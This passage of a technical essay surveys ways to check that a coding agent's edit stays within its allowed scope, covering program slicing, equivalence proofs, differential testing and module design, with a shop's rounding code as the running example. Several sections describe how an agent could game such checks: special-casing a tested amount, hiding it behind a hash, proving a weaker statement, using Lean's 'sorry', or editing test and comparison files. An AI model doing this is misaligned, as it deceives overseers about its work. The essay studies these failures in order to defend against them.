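An ordinary slice concerns a variable at one point in a program, while a decomposition slice covers every computation of that variable. Gallagher and Binkley define it as the union of the slices for the variable at each statement that assigns it and at the end of the code. Here is the shop's rounding squeezed into three lines, where `order` and `returned` hold the amounts before rounding:

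```python
mode = ROUND_HALF_EVEN                            # 1
invoice = order.quantize(CENT, rounding=mode)     # 2
refund = returned.quantize(CENT, rounding=mode)   # 3
```

The decomposition slice for `invoice` is lines 1 and 2, and the one for `refund` is lines 1 and 3. A maintainer who wants to change `invoice` sorts the statements into three parts:

| Part | Statements | For `invoice` |
|---|---|---|
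| Independent | In this variable's slice and no other | Line 2 |
| Dependent | In this variable's slice and at least one other | Line 1 |
| Complement | Everything except the independent part | Lines 1 and 3 |

Line 1 belongs to both the slice and the complement, because refunds need it too.

An earlier survey by Binkley and Gallagher gives the editing rules. Maintainers may change only independent statements. They may assign a new value to an existing variable only if all its assignments are in the independent part, as with `invoice` but not `mode`. They may also create variables whose names the complement doesn't already use. By the same reasoning, a new `if` may not enclose line 1, since it would then determine whether refunds get a rounding mode.

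An edit that follows these rules leaves the complement's text unchanged and changes no value that the complement reads, so the complement computes the same results. The rules forbid changing line 1 to `ROUND_HALF_UP` but allow the same change in line 2, where it affects only invoices. A path rule can't make that distinction, because all three lines may be in one file.

Gallagher turned the rules into an editor for C programs. *The Surgeon's Assistant* (Gallagher, Kuhn and Smith, 1995) describes how the editor shows the chosen slice beside its complement and accepts only changes that can't affect the complement. The maintainer tests the edited slice as a separate program, and the tool then merges it with the complement, which doesn't need retesting. Gallagher, Wallace and colleagues (1998) later had a graphical interface for combining and inspecting slices. A harness could apply the same rules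 to an agent's edit calls, refusing a call based on the statements it changes, not just the file they are in.

The rules also forbid some harmless edits, though. In the shop's real program, the slices for invoices and refunds both include the body of `round_money`. The clean fix described earlier, giving `round_money` an optional mode, changes that shared body, so the rules forbid it even though refunds would stay the same. The agent would have to write a separate rounding call in `invoice.py`.

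Many variables may have no independent part. Gallagher, Hall and Black report in *Reducing Regression Test Size by Exclusion* that decomposition slices for different variables are often identical, and that merging the duplicates cut the number of slices by 50% to 60% on average. If two variables have the same slice, every statement in it contributes to both, so under the rules the maintainer can't edit any of it until the tool treats the two variables as one.

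The guarantee also depends on the slicer's accuracy. In one of Gallagher and colleagues' examples, a programmer deletes a call that prepares a terminal for graphics but keeps the next call, which draws a line. If the two slices don't overlap, their method skips the tests for drawing lines. They expect real slices to overlap because both functions use the terminal. A slicer that missed this shared state would let the deletion through, just as it would let the `getcontext` edit through if it didn't treat the decimal context as a variable.

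### When two programs share a slice

A harness can also compare slices of the old and new programs after the agent has finished. The Slicing Theorem, which Reps and Yang proved in *The Semantics of Program Slicing*, justifies this. It guarantees that if a program and one of its slices start with the same values and the program finishes, then the slice also finishes, and each statement in the slice computes the same sequence of values in both.

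It follows that if two programs *P* and *P′* have the same slice for a result *s*, they give the same final value for *s* whenever both finish, because each agrees with the slice they share. A tool can therefore check an edit by slicing both programs from every result outside the scope *S* and comparing the slices. According to Binkley and Gallagher, a tool can find all the affected statements with one forward slice through the new program, starting from the statements whose incoming arrows in the dependence graph have changed. The time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

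The `getcontext` edit adds a line from `invoice.py` to the slice for refunds, so the check correctly raises an alarm. It also raises one for the harmless `localcontext` edit. When the `localcontext` block ends, Python writes the old mode back into the context, and the refund code later reads it from there, so the slice changes even though the value is the same.

Reps and Yang's proofs cover a small language of simple variables, assignments, conditionals and `while` loops. The corollary also requires both programs to finish, so it doesn't cover an edit that adds an endless loop.

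### Merging the work of two agents

Reps and Yang wanted their theorems for a different purpose, merging separately edited versions of a program, which coding agents have made more pressing. In *Integrating Noninterfering Versions of Programs*, Horwitz, Prins and Reps (1989) start from a program, *Base*, and two edited copies, *A* and *B*, and ask whether one program can combine both sets of changes. Merging the text doesn't guarantee how the result will behave. One Unix merging tool, depending on the order of its inputs, turned their example into either a program without *A*'s change or one that never computed one of its two results.

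Suppose the shop runs two agents at once. The first may edit only `money.py`, where it switches `round_money` to half-up rounding. The second may edit only `refund.py`, where it adds a return fee of 0.10. Neither agent can edit the other's file, so Git merges their edits without a conflict.

| Version | Pays out for a refund of 2.125 |
|---|---|
| *Base* | 2.12 |
| *A*, half-up rounding | 2.13 |
| *B*, return fee | 2.02 |
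| Merged text | 2.03 |

The customer gets 2.03, which none of the three versions would have paid. Horwitz and colleagues say that *A* and *B* interfere if, for some starting values, the three versions each compute a different result for the same variable. By that definition, these two edits interfere, even though each agent edited only its own file.

No algorithm can detect interference exactly, so this one uses slices and may report interference where there is none. It first finds the affected points of each copy, meaning the statements whose backward slice differs from the one in *Base*. It then joins three sets of slices into one dependence graph: those for *A*'s affected points, those for *B*'s, and those for the points that neither copy affected. Finally, it checks that each affected point has the same slice in the merged graph as in the copy it came from. In the shop, both copies affect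 the statement that pays a refund. Its slice in the merged graph contains both half-up rounding and the fee, so it matches neither copy's slice, and the algorithm reports interference.

Under Reps and Yang's Integration Theorem, a successfully merged program finishes for any starting values on which *Base*, *A* and *B* all finish. It agrees with *A* wherever *A* differs from *Base*, with *B* wherever *B* differs from *Base*, and with all three where they agree.

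### Proving two versions equivalent

Slice comparison treats every rewritten statement as a change. If an agent replaces `price * quantity` with `quantity * price`, every slice that contains the line differs. To accept such an edit, a tool has to compare what the two versions compute.

In *Regression verification*, Godlin and Strichman give three reasons why proving that two versions of a program behave the same should be easier than proving that a program is correct. Nobody has to write a specification, because the old version serves as one. The problem divides naturally into smaller ones. Finally, the hardest part of a proof about loops is finding a statement that stays true on every pass. Here, the prover can usually use the statement that the two versions still match.

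The division works one pair of functions at a time. As Microsoft's summary of a talk by Strichman describes it, the tool replaces functions that it has already proved equivalent with "uninterpreted functions". These are symbols about which the prover may assume only that equal inputs give equal outputs. Suppose the old invoice code returns `round_money(price * quantity)` and the new code returns `round_money(quantity * price)`. With *R* standing for `round_money` in both versions, the prover has to show that

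*R*(*price* × *quantity*) = *R*(*quantity* × *price*).

The two products are equal, so the results are too, and the prover never has to look at how `round_money` rounds.

If a function calls itself, the prover also has to assume that the inner calls give equal results in both versions to show that the whole functions do. Tools commonly turn loops into recursive functions so that the same rule covers them.

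This usually establishes partial equivalence, which *Regression Verification for unbalanced recursive functions* (Strichman and Veitsman, 2016) defines as two programs giving equal outputs on equal inputs whenever both finish. An endless loop is partially equivalent to every program because it never finishes. An agent could replace all the refund code with `while True: pass` and satisfy the definition. *Inference rules for proving the equivalence of recursive procedures* (Godlin and Strichman, 2008) therefore provides a separate rule for proving mutual termination, meaning that one version finishes on an input exactly when the other does. It also provides a rule for programs that keep running and answering requests, as the shop's server does.

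### Checking only the assertions

Full equivalence is too strict a requirement for code that the task is supposed to change. Differential assertion checking instead checks whether any assertion that held before an edit fails after it. It builds on SymDiff, a tool that combines each old procedure with its new counterpart into one procedure that runs both. A prover designed for single programs can then compare the two versions.

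Suppose the shop refunds half of a payment and the code asserts that two such refunds never exceed the payment. The agent then switches `round_money` to half-up:

| Payment | Half of it | Old refund | New refund | Assertion before | Assertion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.24 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 | Holds | Holds |
| 4.25 | 2.125 | 2.12 | 2.13 | Holds | Fails |
| 4.27 | 2.135 | 2.14 | 2.14 | Fails | Fails |

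An ordinary verifier might report the payment of 4.27, which already failed before the agent's edit. The differential check skips it and reports 4.25, where the edit caused the failure. But it can only find violations of assertions that somebody wrote. If the code asserted only that a refund never exceeds the payment, all three rows would pass before and after the edit.

### Equivalent code with different inputs

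*Refining Interprocedural Change-Impact Analysis using Equivalence Relations* (Gyori, Lahiri and Partush, 2017) combines the two approaches. Its analysis follows dependences from an edit, as a slicer does, but stops where SymDiff proves that the value passed along is the same in both versions.

Proving a procedure equivalent before and after an edit doesn't prove that its output will stay the same. In an example from Gyori and colleagues, a C procedure prints a version number followed by a separator. Its code is the same before and after the edit, so an equivalence checker passes it, but an edited caller now gives it a different separator and the output changes. Gyori and colleagues therefore check whether a procedure receives the same values in both versions, in every run of the whole program, and whether it turns equal inputs into equal outputs. The effect of an edit stops spreading through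 the procedure only if both are true.

This method could, in principle, distinguish the shop's two context edits. It treats a global variable, here the rounding mode, as an extra input and output of every procedure, including `invoice_total`. The prover can show that the old program and the `localcontext` version both leave the mode unchanged, so no effect reaches the refunds. The `getcontext` version always leaves the mode set to half-up, and the analysis traces this to every later refund in the thread.

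The team tested a prototype on 322 changes to 12 C programs of 142 to 6,205 lines. Of these, 164 were real changes from five GitHub projects and 158 were faults that earlier researchers had planted in benchmark programs. The table compares the prototype with following arrows alone, for six of the programs:

| Program | Changes | Average cut in affected lines | Time, arrows only | Time with equivalence proofs |
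|---|---|---|---|---|
| `theft` (test generator) | 2 | 77% | 4 s | 290 s |
| `schedule` (benchmark) | 9 | 71% | 1 s | 31 s |
| `tinyvm` (virtual machine) | 61 | 44% | 69 s | 169 s |
| `tcas` (benchmark) | 41 | 9% | 1 s | 10 s |
| `mdp` (slide viewer) | 91 | 7% | 28 s | 173 s |
| `space` (benchmark) | 38 | No full result | 59 s | Over an hour |

Gyori and colleagues report an average reduction of 35%, with a median running time 19 times as long. The 35% matches the average over the 12 programs if `space` is counted as zero. That average gives the two changes to `theft` as much weight as the 91 to `mdp`. The average is about 24% if each change for which the full analysis finished is weighted equally.

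The prototype can also stop early and still give a safe answer. It first compares only the edited procedures, then adds their callers and callees, and continues outward. On `space`, going three calls out from the edit took 32 minutes and reduced the number of lines counted as affected by 44%.

Some of the behaviours still on the list are false alarms. The prototype marks every line of an edited procedure as affected, fails to match some rewritten loops, and loses track of equal values when several pointers lead to the same kind of data. The rest are behaviours the edit really can affect. For example, if an agent changes the mode in `round_money`, refunds can change too, so no correct proof can remove them from the list.

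### The proof obligation

A proof obligation is a statement that somebody has to prove before a check accepts a program. For a scope check it is

for every *x* not in *S*, *P*(*x*) = *P′*(*x*).

This restates the earlier condition, that Δ(*P*, *P′*) lies inside *S*, as a statement to prove. The condition also covers termination, because *P*(*x*) can take the value "no answer". The old program serves as the specification for everything the task was not supposed to change.

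A history *x* can contain any number of requests, so a prover can't take them one by one. The usual solution is to find a relation between the state of *P* and the state of *P′* that survives every request. In the shop, a natural choice is that both versions have the same rounding mode in each thread and the same stored data. The proof then has three steps:

1. The relation holds when both versions start.
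2. If it holds and both versions handle the same request, it still holds afterwards, even if the request was for an invoice.
3. If it holds and the request is not for an invoice, both versions give the same answer.

The edit to `money.py` fails at step 3, with a refund of 2.125 as the counterexample. The `getcontext` edit fails at step 2, because the modes differ after the first invoice.

The `localcontext` edit passes all three if the shop doesn't store its invoice totals. If it does, step 2 fails here too, since an invoice for 2.125 is stored as 2.13 in the new version's database and 2.12 in the old one's. When the refund code never reads the stored totals, a weaker relation that leaves them out is enough to complete the proof. When refunds do come from those totals, a customer who paid 2.13 should get 2.13 back, so the changed refund is a proper consequence of the task. The failed proof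 then shows that the original request left this case open, and the developer has to widen *S* to include refunds of invoices issued under the new rule.

### Saying what a procedure leaves alone

Program verifiers need a similar guarantee within a single version. To prove anything about code that calls `invoice_total`, a verifier has to establish what the call leaves unchanged. Listing everything that stays the same would be impractical, so programmers write a frame condition, which limits what the call may change.

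In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a method's `modifies` clause lists the existing objects that the method may change. The verifier rejects a method that could change any others, and a method without the clause may change none. The clause resembles a writable set for data, except that the verifier checks it for every possible run before the program starts.

Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, builds the same idea into its rules of proof. It writes {*A*} *C* {*B*} to mean that if *A* is true before the code *C* runs, then *C* runs without a memory error and *B* is true when it finishes. It also writes *A* ∗ *F* to mean that memory splits into two parts that don't overlap, with *A* true of one and *F* true of the other. The frame rule is

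from {*A*} *C* {*B*}, infer {*A* ∗ *F*} *C* {*B* ∗ *F*}.

Here *F* can be any fact about the rest of memory, as long as *C* does not assign to any variable that appears in *F*. The rule is sound because the first statement must describe all the existing memory that *C* uses. The verifier can therefore reuse a proof about a small piece of code in a large program without examining the rest.

For the shop, let *F* be "the shared rounding mode is half-even". If `invoice_total` never touches the context, the frame rule alone guarantees that *F* stays true. The `getcontext` version writes to the context, so its proof has to include the mode in *A*, and the frame rule no longer guarantees *F*. The same applies to the `localcontext` version, even though it changes the context only temporarily. For that version, the programmer has to add a condition to *B* that the mode is the same afterwards, and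 a verifier can confirm it.

Frame conditions don't constrain what a procedure returns or how long it takes. `round_money` modifies no state either before or after the agent's edit, so both versions satisfy even the strictest `modifies` clause, although the refunds change. Frame conditions can prevent an edit from changing state that other code can read, as the `getcontext` edit does, but checking a function's return value requires an equivalence proof or a separate specification.

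### Objections to relying on proof

Most repositories contain no formal specification of what the program should do, and comparing versions avoids the need for one. The developer still has to declare *S*, which is a smaller specification, but "only invoices may change" is far easier to write than a full account of invoices. If *S* is too narrow, the check produces a counterexample that the developer can inspect, but an *S* that is too wide lets the check accept unwanted changes without reporting them.

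*The program chooses its code while it runs.* Call graphs miss name lookups like the one in `export.py`, and these lookups also defeat most proofs because the prover has to allow for any function. The developer can limit the lookup to a fixed table of permitted functions, so that the prover can check each one. For code loaded while the program runs, such as a plug-in, a proof can only assume that both versions load the same code.

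*Threads interfere with each other.* Proving functions equivalent one pair at a time relies on equal inputs giving equal outputs. If another thread can change a shared variable while a function runs, the function may return different results for the same inputs. A proof then has to show that both versions have the same set of possible results, and it can no longer treat each function separately. The problem is smaller when threads share little. For example, each thread has its own decimal context, so a proof about rounding can usually cover one thread at a time.

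*The proof ignores time.* Two versions can give identical answers while one takes a hundred times as long. If response times count as behaviour, almost any edit would fail a strict test of equality, so leaving them out of *P*(*x*) and measuring them separately is more practical. Deadlines are harder to leave out, because the customer's browser can time out before a slow answer arrives.

*The program interacts with the outside world.* Gyori and colleagues treat everything a program reads from files and the network as an input fixed in advance, the same for both versions. This assumption holds for a price list that nobody changes, but not for a payment service, whose reply depends on what the program sent. A sound proof must therefore include outgoing messages in the observable result. If both versions send the same messages in the same order, the proof can assume that they receive the same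 replies. If the new version sends the payment service a different amount to charge, the proof fails at that message.

One objection is that these proofs take too much computing time. Strichman and Veitsman argue that the effort depends on how much the two versions differ in meaning, not on their size, which would suit small edits to big programs. That argument has limits, because the analysis of `space`, a program of about 6,200 lines, used up its hour. However, Gyori and colleagues were tackling a harder problem than equivalence, and provers and computers are faster now than in 2017. The proof also doesn't have to cover everything. The harness can give the prover ten minutes, accept what it proves, and leave the remaining procedures to tests and reviewers.

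### If the agent writes the proof

When automatic provers fail, a person can write the proof, but that takes skill and far more time than most edits are worth. Language models can now do much of this work by writing long proofs that a computer checks. The agent does not have to be trusted, because the proof checker is a fairly small program that accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules, regardless of who wrote the proof. The harness could require the agent to submit a proof with its edit and run the checker before accepting the edit.

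The developer then has to control the statement being proved. An agent that can't prove that refunds stay the same might instead prove that they stay the same for amounts with at most two decimals, which is true but useless. It could also widen *S*. Lean, a widely used proof language, lets an author assume a statement as an axiom or mark a missing proof with `sorry`, and the harness has to reject both. Locking the statement works better than locking a test, because an agent can fit its code to the one amount in a read-only test but not to a statement about every amount.

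When proofs become easier to produce, the work around them doesn't become easier to the same degree. A proof is about a mathematical model of the program, and somebody has to check that the model matches what runs. Python's official reference describes the language in English, not in formal rules, and the shop also depends on a database, a web server and several packages that would each need a model. Easier proving is therefore likely to save the most work on self-contained calculations such as `round_money`, and the least where an edit's effects pass through stored data or other people's services. For a project written in a language with a mature verifier, much of the model already exists.

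A failed proof attempt is also hard to interpret unless it produces a counterexample. If the prover finds one, as it would with a refund of 2.125, the developer can see what went wrong. If an agent works on a proof for an hour and gives up, the edit may have broken something, or the proof may have been too hard to find.

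## Can running the program show whether an edit stayed in scope?

When an attempt at a proof produces neither a proof nor a counterexample, the harness can still use differential testing, which runs the old and new programs on the same inputs and compares the results. This needs no formal model of Python or the database, and each difference it finds comes with an input that the developer can try. It can't rule out further differences, though. *Towards Differential Program Analysis* (2003) points out that any search for them is bound to be imperfect.

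### Comparing the old program with the new one

In the shop, the check takes five steps:

1. Before the agent starts, the harness saves a copy of the old program, its packages and its stored data.
2. When the agent stops, the harness prepares a set of inputs. Each is a history, such as an invoice request followed by a refund request.
3. It runs both versions on each history, starting every run from a fresh copy of the same data.
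4. It records every history for which the two versions answer differently.
5. It checks whether each recorded history belongs to *S*, the set of behaviours that the task may change.

If the harness runs the histories *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*n*</sub>, the edit passes when

{ *x*<sub>*i*</sub> : *P*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) ≠ *P′*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) } ⊆ *S*.

This is the earlier scope condition, limited to the histories that the harness ran. The edit that switched `round_money` to half-up rounding fails it:

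| Request | Old answer | New answer | In *S*? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice for 2.124 | 2.12 | 2.12 | Yes | No difference |
| Invoice for 2.125 | 2.12 | 2.13 | Yes | Allowed difference |
| Refund of 2.124 | 2.12 | 2.12 | No | No difference |
| Refund of 2.125 | 2.12 | 2.13 | No | Out of scope |

The check again takes its expected answers from the old program, so it can't find a bug that both versions share. It also accepts any change inside *S*, even a wrong one, so the new invoices still need ordinary tests.

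Gulzar, Zhu and Han, in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, surveyed 117 engineers at Google, where hundreds of teams used differential testing by 2019. They describe its purpose as checking that behaviours that should stay the same do so, and that someone can explain every difference. Teams often sampled their inputs from production data, and about two-thirds used between 1,000 and a million records. The engineers valued the method for showing how a change affected parts of a system that nobody had edited, but they found it slow and complained of noisy results.

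### What do 3,000 clean inputs show?

Suppose the harness draws 3,000 refund histories independently at random, and the two versions agree on all of them. If the versions differ on a share *p* of all such histories, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>3000</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 0.1%. For *n* inputs with no disagreements, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

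A rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 changed refunds in every million. Lowering the bound to 0.001% takes 300,000 inputs.

The bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way. With random three-decimal amounts, the rounding edit changes one refund in 20, so 3,000 draws would almost certainly reveal it. If the harness drew only amounts in whole cents, it would never find the difference. Only relevant histories count toward the bound, so if half of the 3,000 contain only invoices, the bound for refunds is 0.2%.

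Test runs can also miss effects that depend on state carried over between requests. The `getcontext` edit would pass 3,000 runs that each contain a single refund, because no invoice comes first to change the rounding mode. Sending all 3,000 requests to one running server would probably expose the problem, but the requests would no longer be independent, so the formula wouldn't apply.

The bound is also not useful for a rare input that the agent has singled out. Earlier, an agent satisfied a wrong test by returning 2.13 for a refund of exactly 2.125. If refunds can be any three-decimal amount up to 10,000, there are ten million possible amounts, and 3,000 random draws have a 0.03% chance of including that one. To improve the chances, the harness can also test every constant in the diff and the values on either side of it. This takes almost no extra compute, but it fails if the code hides the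 amount, for instance by comparing a hash of it with a stored value.

### How often do patches that pass the tests behave differently?

Refactoring is the simplest case to measure, because *S* is empty and any difference fails the check. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) tested six models on simplifying or speeding up short Python programs. It ran each old and new version on 1,000 or 2,000 inputs from a fuzzer, a tool that generates many varied inputs. Of the 3,538 rewrites that ran properly, 933 (26%) gave a different output at least once, and 202 of those had passed all the existing tests. The models, such as GPT-4o, are old, and the programs are much smaller than a repository.

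Fixing a bug requires changing some behaviour, and few bug reports define *S*, so researchers often use the developers' own fix as a substitute. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 patches by three coding tools for real bugs in Python projects. All had passed the tests that the benchmark uses for scoring, but the projects' full test suites showed that 7.8% broke something.

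PatchDiff looks for further differences between two patches. It runs the developers' tests, records which functions lead to the edited code, and picks up to ten that the tests call directly. A language model then writes tests meant to pass with one patch and fail with the other. PatchDiff found such a test for 29.6% of the patches, and the full test suites had missed most of these differences.

A patch can differ from the developers' fix and still be correct, because two correct fixes can treat an unusual input differently. The researchers inspected 77 of the patches that differed and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51, even though they had the bug report, the tests and the developers' fix.

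Half of the 22 incorrect patches fixed the bug but broke something unrelated. When a setting called `evaluate` was off, SymPy, a mathematics library, wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when creating a point with ordinary ones. The patch skipped the check whenever `evaluate` was off. This fixed ordinary points, but SymPy then also accepted points with imaginary coordinates, which it is supposed to reject. A path rule would have allowed this edit, since the faulty check was the right place to make a change.

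The tools in that study are now dated, but Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, tested 18 models, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. They took 6,728 successful patches from the same benchmark, undid one block of adjacent changed lines at a time, and reran the tests. On average, 11% of a patch's code blocks could each be undone with the tests still passing. For 3,559 of these blocks, a model wrote inputs to compare three programs: the agent's version, that version without the block, and the developers' version.

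| Effect of removing the block | Share of blocks |
|---|---|
| Behaviour changes, and the developers' version matches the one with the block | 35.5% |
| Behaviour changes, and the developers' version matches the one without it | 44.6% |
| Behaviour changes, with mixed results or no match | 8.5% |
| No difference found | 11.5% |

The second row contains 1,586 blocks, roughly one for every four patches. Goel and colleagues call these unrequested changes. Many could be harmless extra checks, but they alter what the program does, and the benchmark's tests don't detect them.

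These figures don't show that agents overstep more than people. Judged by the tests alone, 88.7% of the agents' code blocks were necessary, compared with 86.4% of the developers'. On a stricter measure the developers scored higher, at 97.0% against 92.5%. But that measure also counts a block as necessary if its effect matches the developers' patch, which is always true of the developers' own blocks.

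### Which differences did the task intend?

A harness can't rely on developers to list *S* for every task, but most tasks come with a description. *Testora* (Pradel, 2025) uses this description to judge differences automatically. It has a language model write up to 40 short programs that use the edited code, then runs them on both versions. It puts any difference in a second prompt, along with the pull request's title, description and discussion, to determine whether the difference is noteworthy, whether it might be random, whether the test uses the public interface with legal inputs, and whether the change matches the developer's intention.

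In one case, developers of SciPy, a library for scientific computing, edited a function so that it would accept more types of array. The edit also changed the function's result for the same list of numbers from 2.3588 to 2.5285. Nothing in the description of the edit called for a different result, so Testora reported the change, and the developers later fixed it.

Testora found 19 regressions that the developers of four Python libraries had merged without noticing. Pradel reported the 13 that still existed, and the developers confirmed 11 and fixed 9. Testora also found 11 changes that had accidentally fixed another bug. A scope check should report those too, since somebody may rely on the old behaviour.

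The judging step had a precision of 55% and a recall of 67%, so nearly half of its alarms were false and it missed a third of the unintended changes. In an earlier version of the paper, replacing the five questions with a single one raised recall from 60% to 91% but cut precision from 58% to 24%. That trade might be acceptable when the goal is to catch regressions and a person reviews the alarms. Newer models may do better than the GPT-4o mini used here, but they can't determine an intention that nobody wrote down. The 51 patches that people couldn't classify suggest that intentions often go unwritten.

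It also matters who wrote the description. If the coding agent titles its pull request "Use half-up rounding", the changed refunds match the title even if the developer asked for something else. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng et al., 2026) similarly warns that tests can share the misreading of the issue that produced the faulty patch. The harness should therefore check differences against the developer's original request. Requests are often short, so this will leave more cases undecided.

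### Tests written for a single change

A person has to judge those cases, and Meta has tried to make that judgment quick. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that pass on the old version and fail on the new one. Developers can't add such a test to the project's permanent suite while the change stands, so they use it only to decide whether the change should have broken it.

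In Meta's best method, a language model uses a change's code, title and summary to infer what the change is meant to do, then lists ways the attempt could go wrong. For each risk, the model plants a matching fault in the old version and writes a test that detects it. The harness then runs these tests on the real change. At least one test failed for 7.9% of the changes the method was tried on, compared with 4.0% for a simpler method that treated the change itself as the fault to detect.

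Becker and colleagues used five methods to generate 22,126 tests, of which 231 passed before the code change and failed after it. Most such failures reflect intended changes or badly written tests. Filtering them with fixed rules and a group of language models cut the number that people had to review by about 70%. Over about six weeks, the team contacted 41 engineers. Eight confirmed a real bug, and four of the bugs would have caused serious failures. The team doesn't report how many bugs the method missed. They also chose changes that already looked risky, so the success rate may not carry over to ordinary edits.

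The engineers didn't have to read any test code at first. They read a message describing the old and new behaviour and judged whether the difference was expected. Dismissing a false alarm took a few minutes at most. In the shop, the developer would decide whether a refund of 2.125 should now pay 2.13 instead of 2.12, which they can do without reading any of the agent's code.

In *ADAPT* (2026), an agent writes tests for one pull request with the opposite aim. The tests must fail on the old version and pass on the new one. Such tests help confirm that a change took effect, but they are written on the assumption that the new behaviour is correct, so a test that checks for a refund of 2.13 would meet the requirement.

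If the developer rejects a difference, removing its cause automatically is risky. Goel and colleagues had models review their own patches and drop any block they couldn't justify. The models found only 36% of the unneeded blocks, though few patches stopped working. Undoing every block that wasn't needed to pass the agent's tests and the project's visible tests removed 67% of the unneeded blocks, but 11% of the patches then no longer fixed the bug.

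### Reaching the edited code

Comparing the old and new versions of a program can't show what an edit changed unless some input reaches the edited code. Existing tests aren't enough, because developers balance thoroughness against cost. Jin, Orso and Xie point out in *Automated behavioral regression testing* (2010) that the resulting tests usually exercise only a small part of what a program can do. Their tool, described in *BERT*, therefore generated many inputs aimed at the changed code.

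*DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) makes this more reliable in two ways. It searches the call graph for public functions that lead to the edited code and tells the model how to call them. After each round, it also marks the changed lines that no test has reached, including lines deleted from the old version, and asks the model for tests that reach them.

| Method | Pull requests with a difference found, of 439 | Changed lines reached | Cost per pull request | Time |
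|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testora | 251 | 77.1% | $0.018 | 9 minutes |
| Testora with five times as many tests requested | 277 | 80.7% | $0.045 | 25 minutes |
| DiffTestGen | 350 | 92.7% | $0.041 | 16 minutes |

Information about how to call the code mattered most, and on its own it raised the total from 251 to 330, far more than asking for five times as many tests did. In 70 pull requests, only DiffTestGen found a difference. The automatic judge flagged seven of these as regressions, and Hu and colleagues confirmed five of the seven by hand.

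Even running every changed line would not show that the shop's edit stayed in scope. A single invoice request runs every line of the `getcontext` edit, but the damage appears only if a refund follows in the same thread. The harness can use impact analysis to choose which requests should follow the one that runs the edited code. The number of possible sequences grows quickly, so the harness will have to sample them.

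### Noise and side effects

Two runs of the same program can differ because of the clock, random numbers or the timing of threads. DiffTestGen strips details such as timestamps from the output, reruns each test, and discards any whose result changes. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times with each patch and keeps those that pass every time with one patch and fail at least once with the other.

That rule still lets some noise through. A test that fails at random one time in 20, regardless of the patch, would survive the reruns about 46% of the time. Requiring 20 failures out of 20 would remove nearly all such tests, but it would also discard real effects that come and go, such as those of the `getcontext` edit on a multithreaded server.

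In such cases, it is better to also run the old version several times and measure how often its own outputs differ. The harness then raises an alarm only if the old and new versions differ clearly more often than that. This takes dozens of runs per history instead of two. Fixing the clock and the random numbers takes fewer runs, but hides any fault that depends on them.

Side effects need a separate check because a program can print the same answer and still store a different value. Testora compares only what each test prints and any error messages, so it would miss a changed database row unless the test printed that row. The harness should also compare the stored data, files and outgoing messages after each run, though this takes longer and produces more noise.

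Testora runs the old and new versions in separate containers, which keeps their files apart. For a payment service, the harness also needs a stand-in for the payment provider, so that neither version charges a real card. Somebody has to build and maintain this stand-in, which returns recorded replies. If the new version sends a different amount, there is no recorded reply to return. The harness can report the changed request as a difference, but it can't show what would have happened next.

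### Keeping the comparison out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit the saved old program, the inputs or the comparison script can make any edit pass. File permissions work well here, because the agent doesn't need to change those files. The benchmark in Goel and colleagues' study restores its own test files before scoring, which matters because 81.5% of the agents' patches edited a test file. The drawback is that useful new tests don't affect the score, so someone has to review them separately.

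The new program must not check its own output. Wu and colleagues recall early repair experiments on the PHP interpreter in which the patched interpreter helped check its own test results. The shop's harness can avoid this by writing both answers to plain text and comparing them in a separate process that loads none of the agent's code.

Hiding the inputs is harder if the agent gets several attempts. Once it has seen a refund fail, it can add a special case for that amount, and that input is no longer a fair test. Wu and colleagues therefore separate the checks an agent sees while working from evidence withheld for the final decision. The sampling bound holds only if the harness draws new inputs after the agent's last edit.

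Repeated attempts weaken the bound even if each is tested on fresh inputs. An edit that changes 0.1% of refunds has a 5% chance of passing a test on 3,000 refunds. If the agent keeps submitting edits with that fault rate, the chance that at least one of the first 14 passes is just over 50%. To keep the overall chance at 5% across ten attempts, the harness needs about 5,300 inputs per attempt. Its failure reports to the agent must also be limited. "Some refunds changed" reveals less than the exact amounts, but makes the fault harder for the agent to find and fix.

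## Can a program be built so that file boundaries limit effects?

A check that compares two versions of the shop has to sample widely, because in an ordinary Python process an edit to almost any file might affect refunds. The check would need to search less if the program were designed so that an edit to `invoice.py` could affect only a few known things. Programmers have worked on such designs since the early 1970s, at first to make programs easier to change.

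### Hiding a decision in one file

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two designs for a program that builds an index. The program takes lines of text, makes a version of each line starting with each of its words, and lists all the versions alphabetically. The conventional design has one module (a separately written part) for each processing step, and the modules share tables in memory. In the other design, each module hides one decision that is likely to change, a criterion Parnas called information hiding. For example, one module hides how the lines are stored, and other modules get characters from it by calling a function.

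| Change | Modules to edit, one per step | Modules to edit, one per hidden decision |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a new input format | One | One |
| Stop keeping every line in main memory | All | One |
| Pack the characters differently | All | One |
| Store the rearranged lines instead of an index to them | Three | One |
| Sort gradually instead of all at once | At least two | One |

Information hiding makes a small writable set practical because an agent can do more tasks by editing one file, but it doesn't limit the effects of those edits. In Parnas's index example, if the storage module returns wrong characters, the whole index is wrong. Parnas also noted that his two designs could produce identical programs once assembled, so the module boundaries may exist only for the people who edit the code.

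In the shop, `money.py` hides the rounding mode but treats invoice rounding and refund rounding as one decision. If each had its own function in its own file, an agent that could edit only the invoice file could switch invoices to half-up and leave refunds unchanged. Changing both would then take two edits.

The designer also has to guess which decisions will change separately. Parnas admitted to a related mistake in the index program, whose interface required the rearranged lines to be in a particular order. Other modules didn't need that order, and requiring it ruled out some simpler designs.

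### Separate processes

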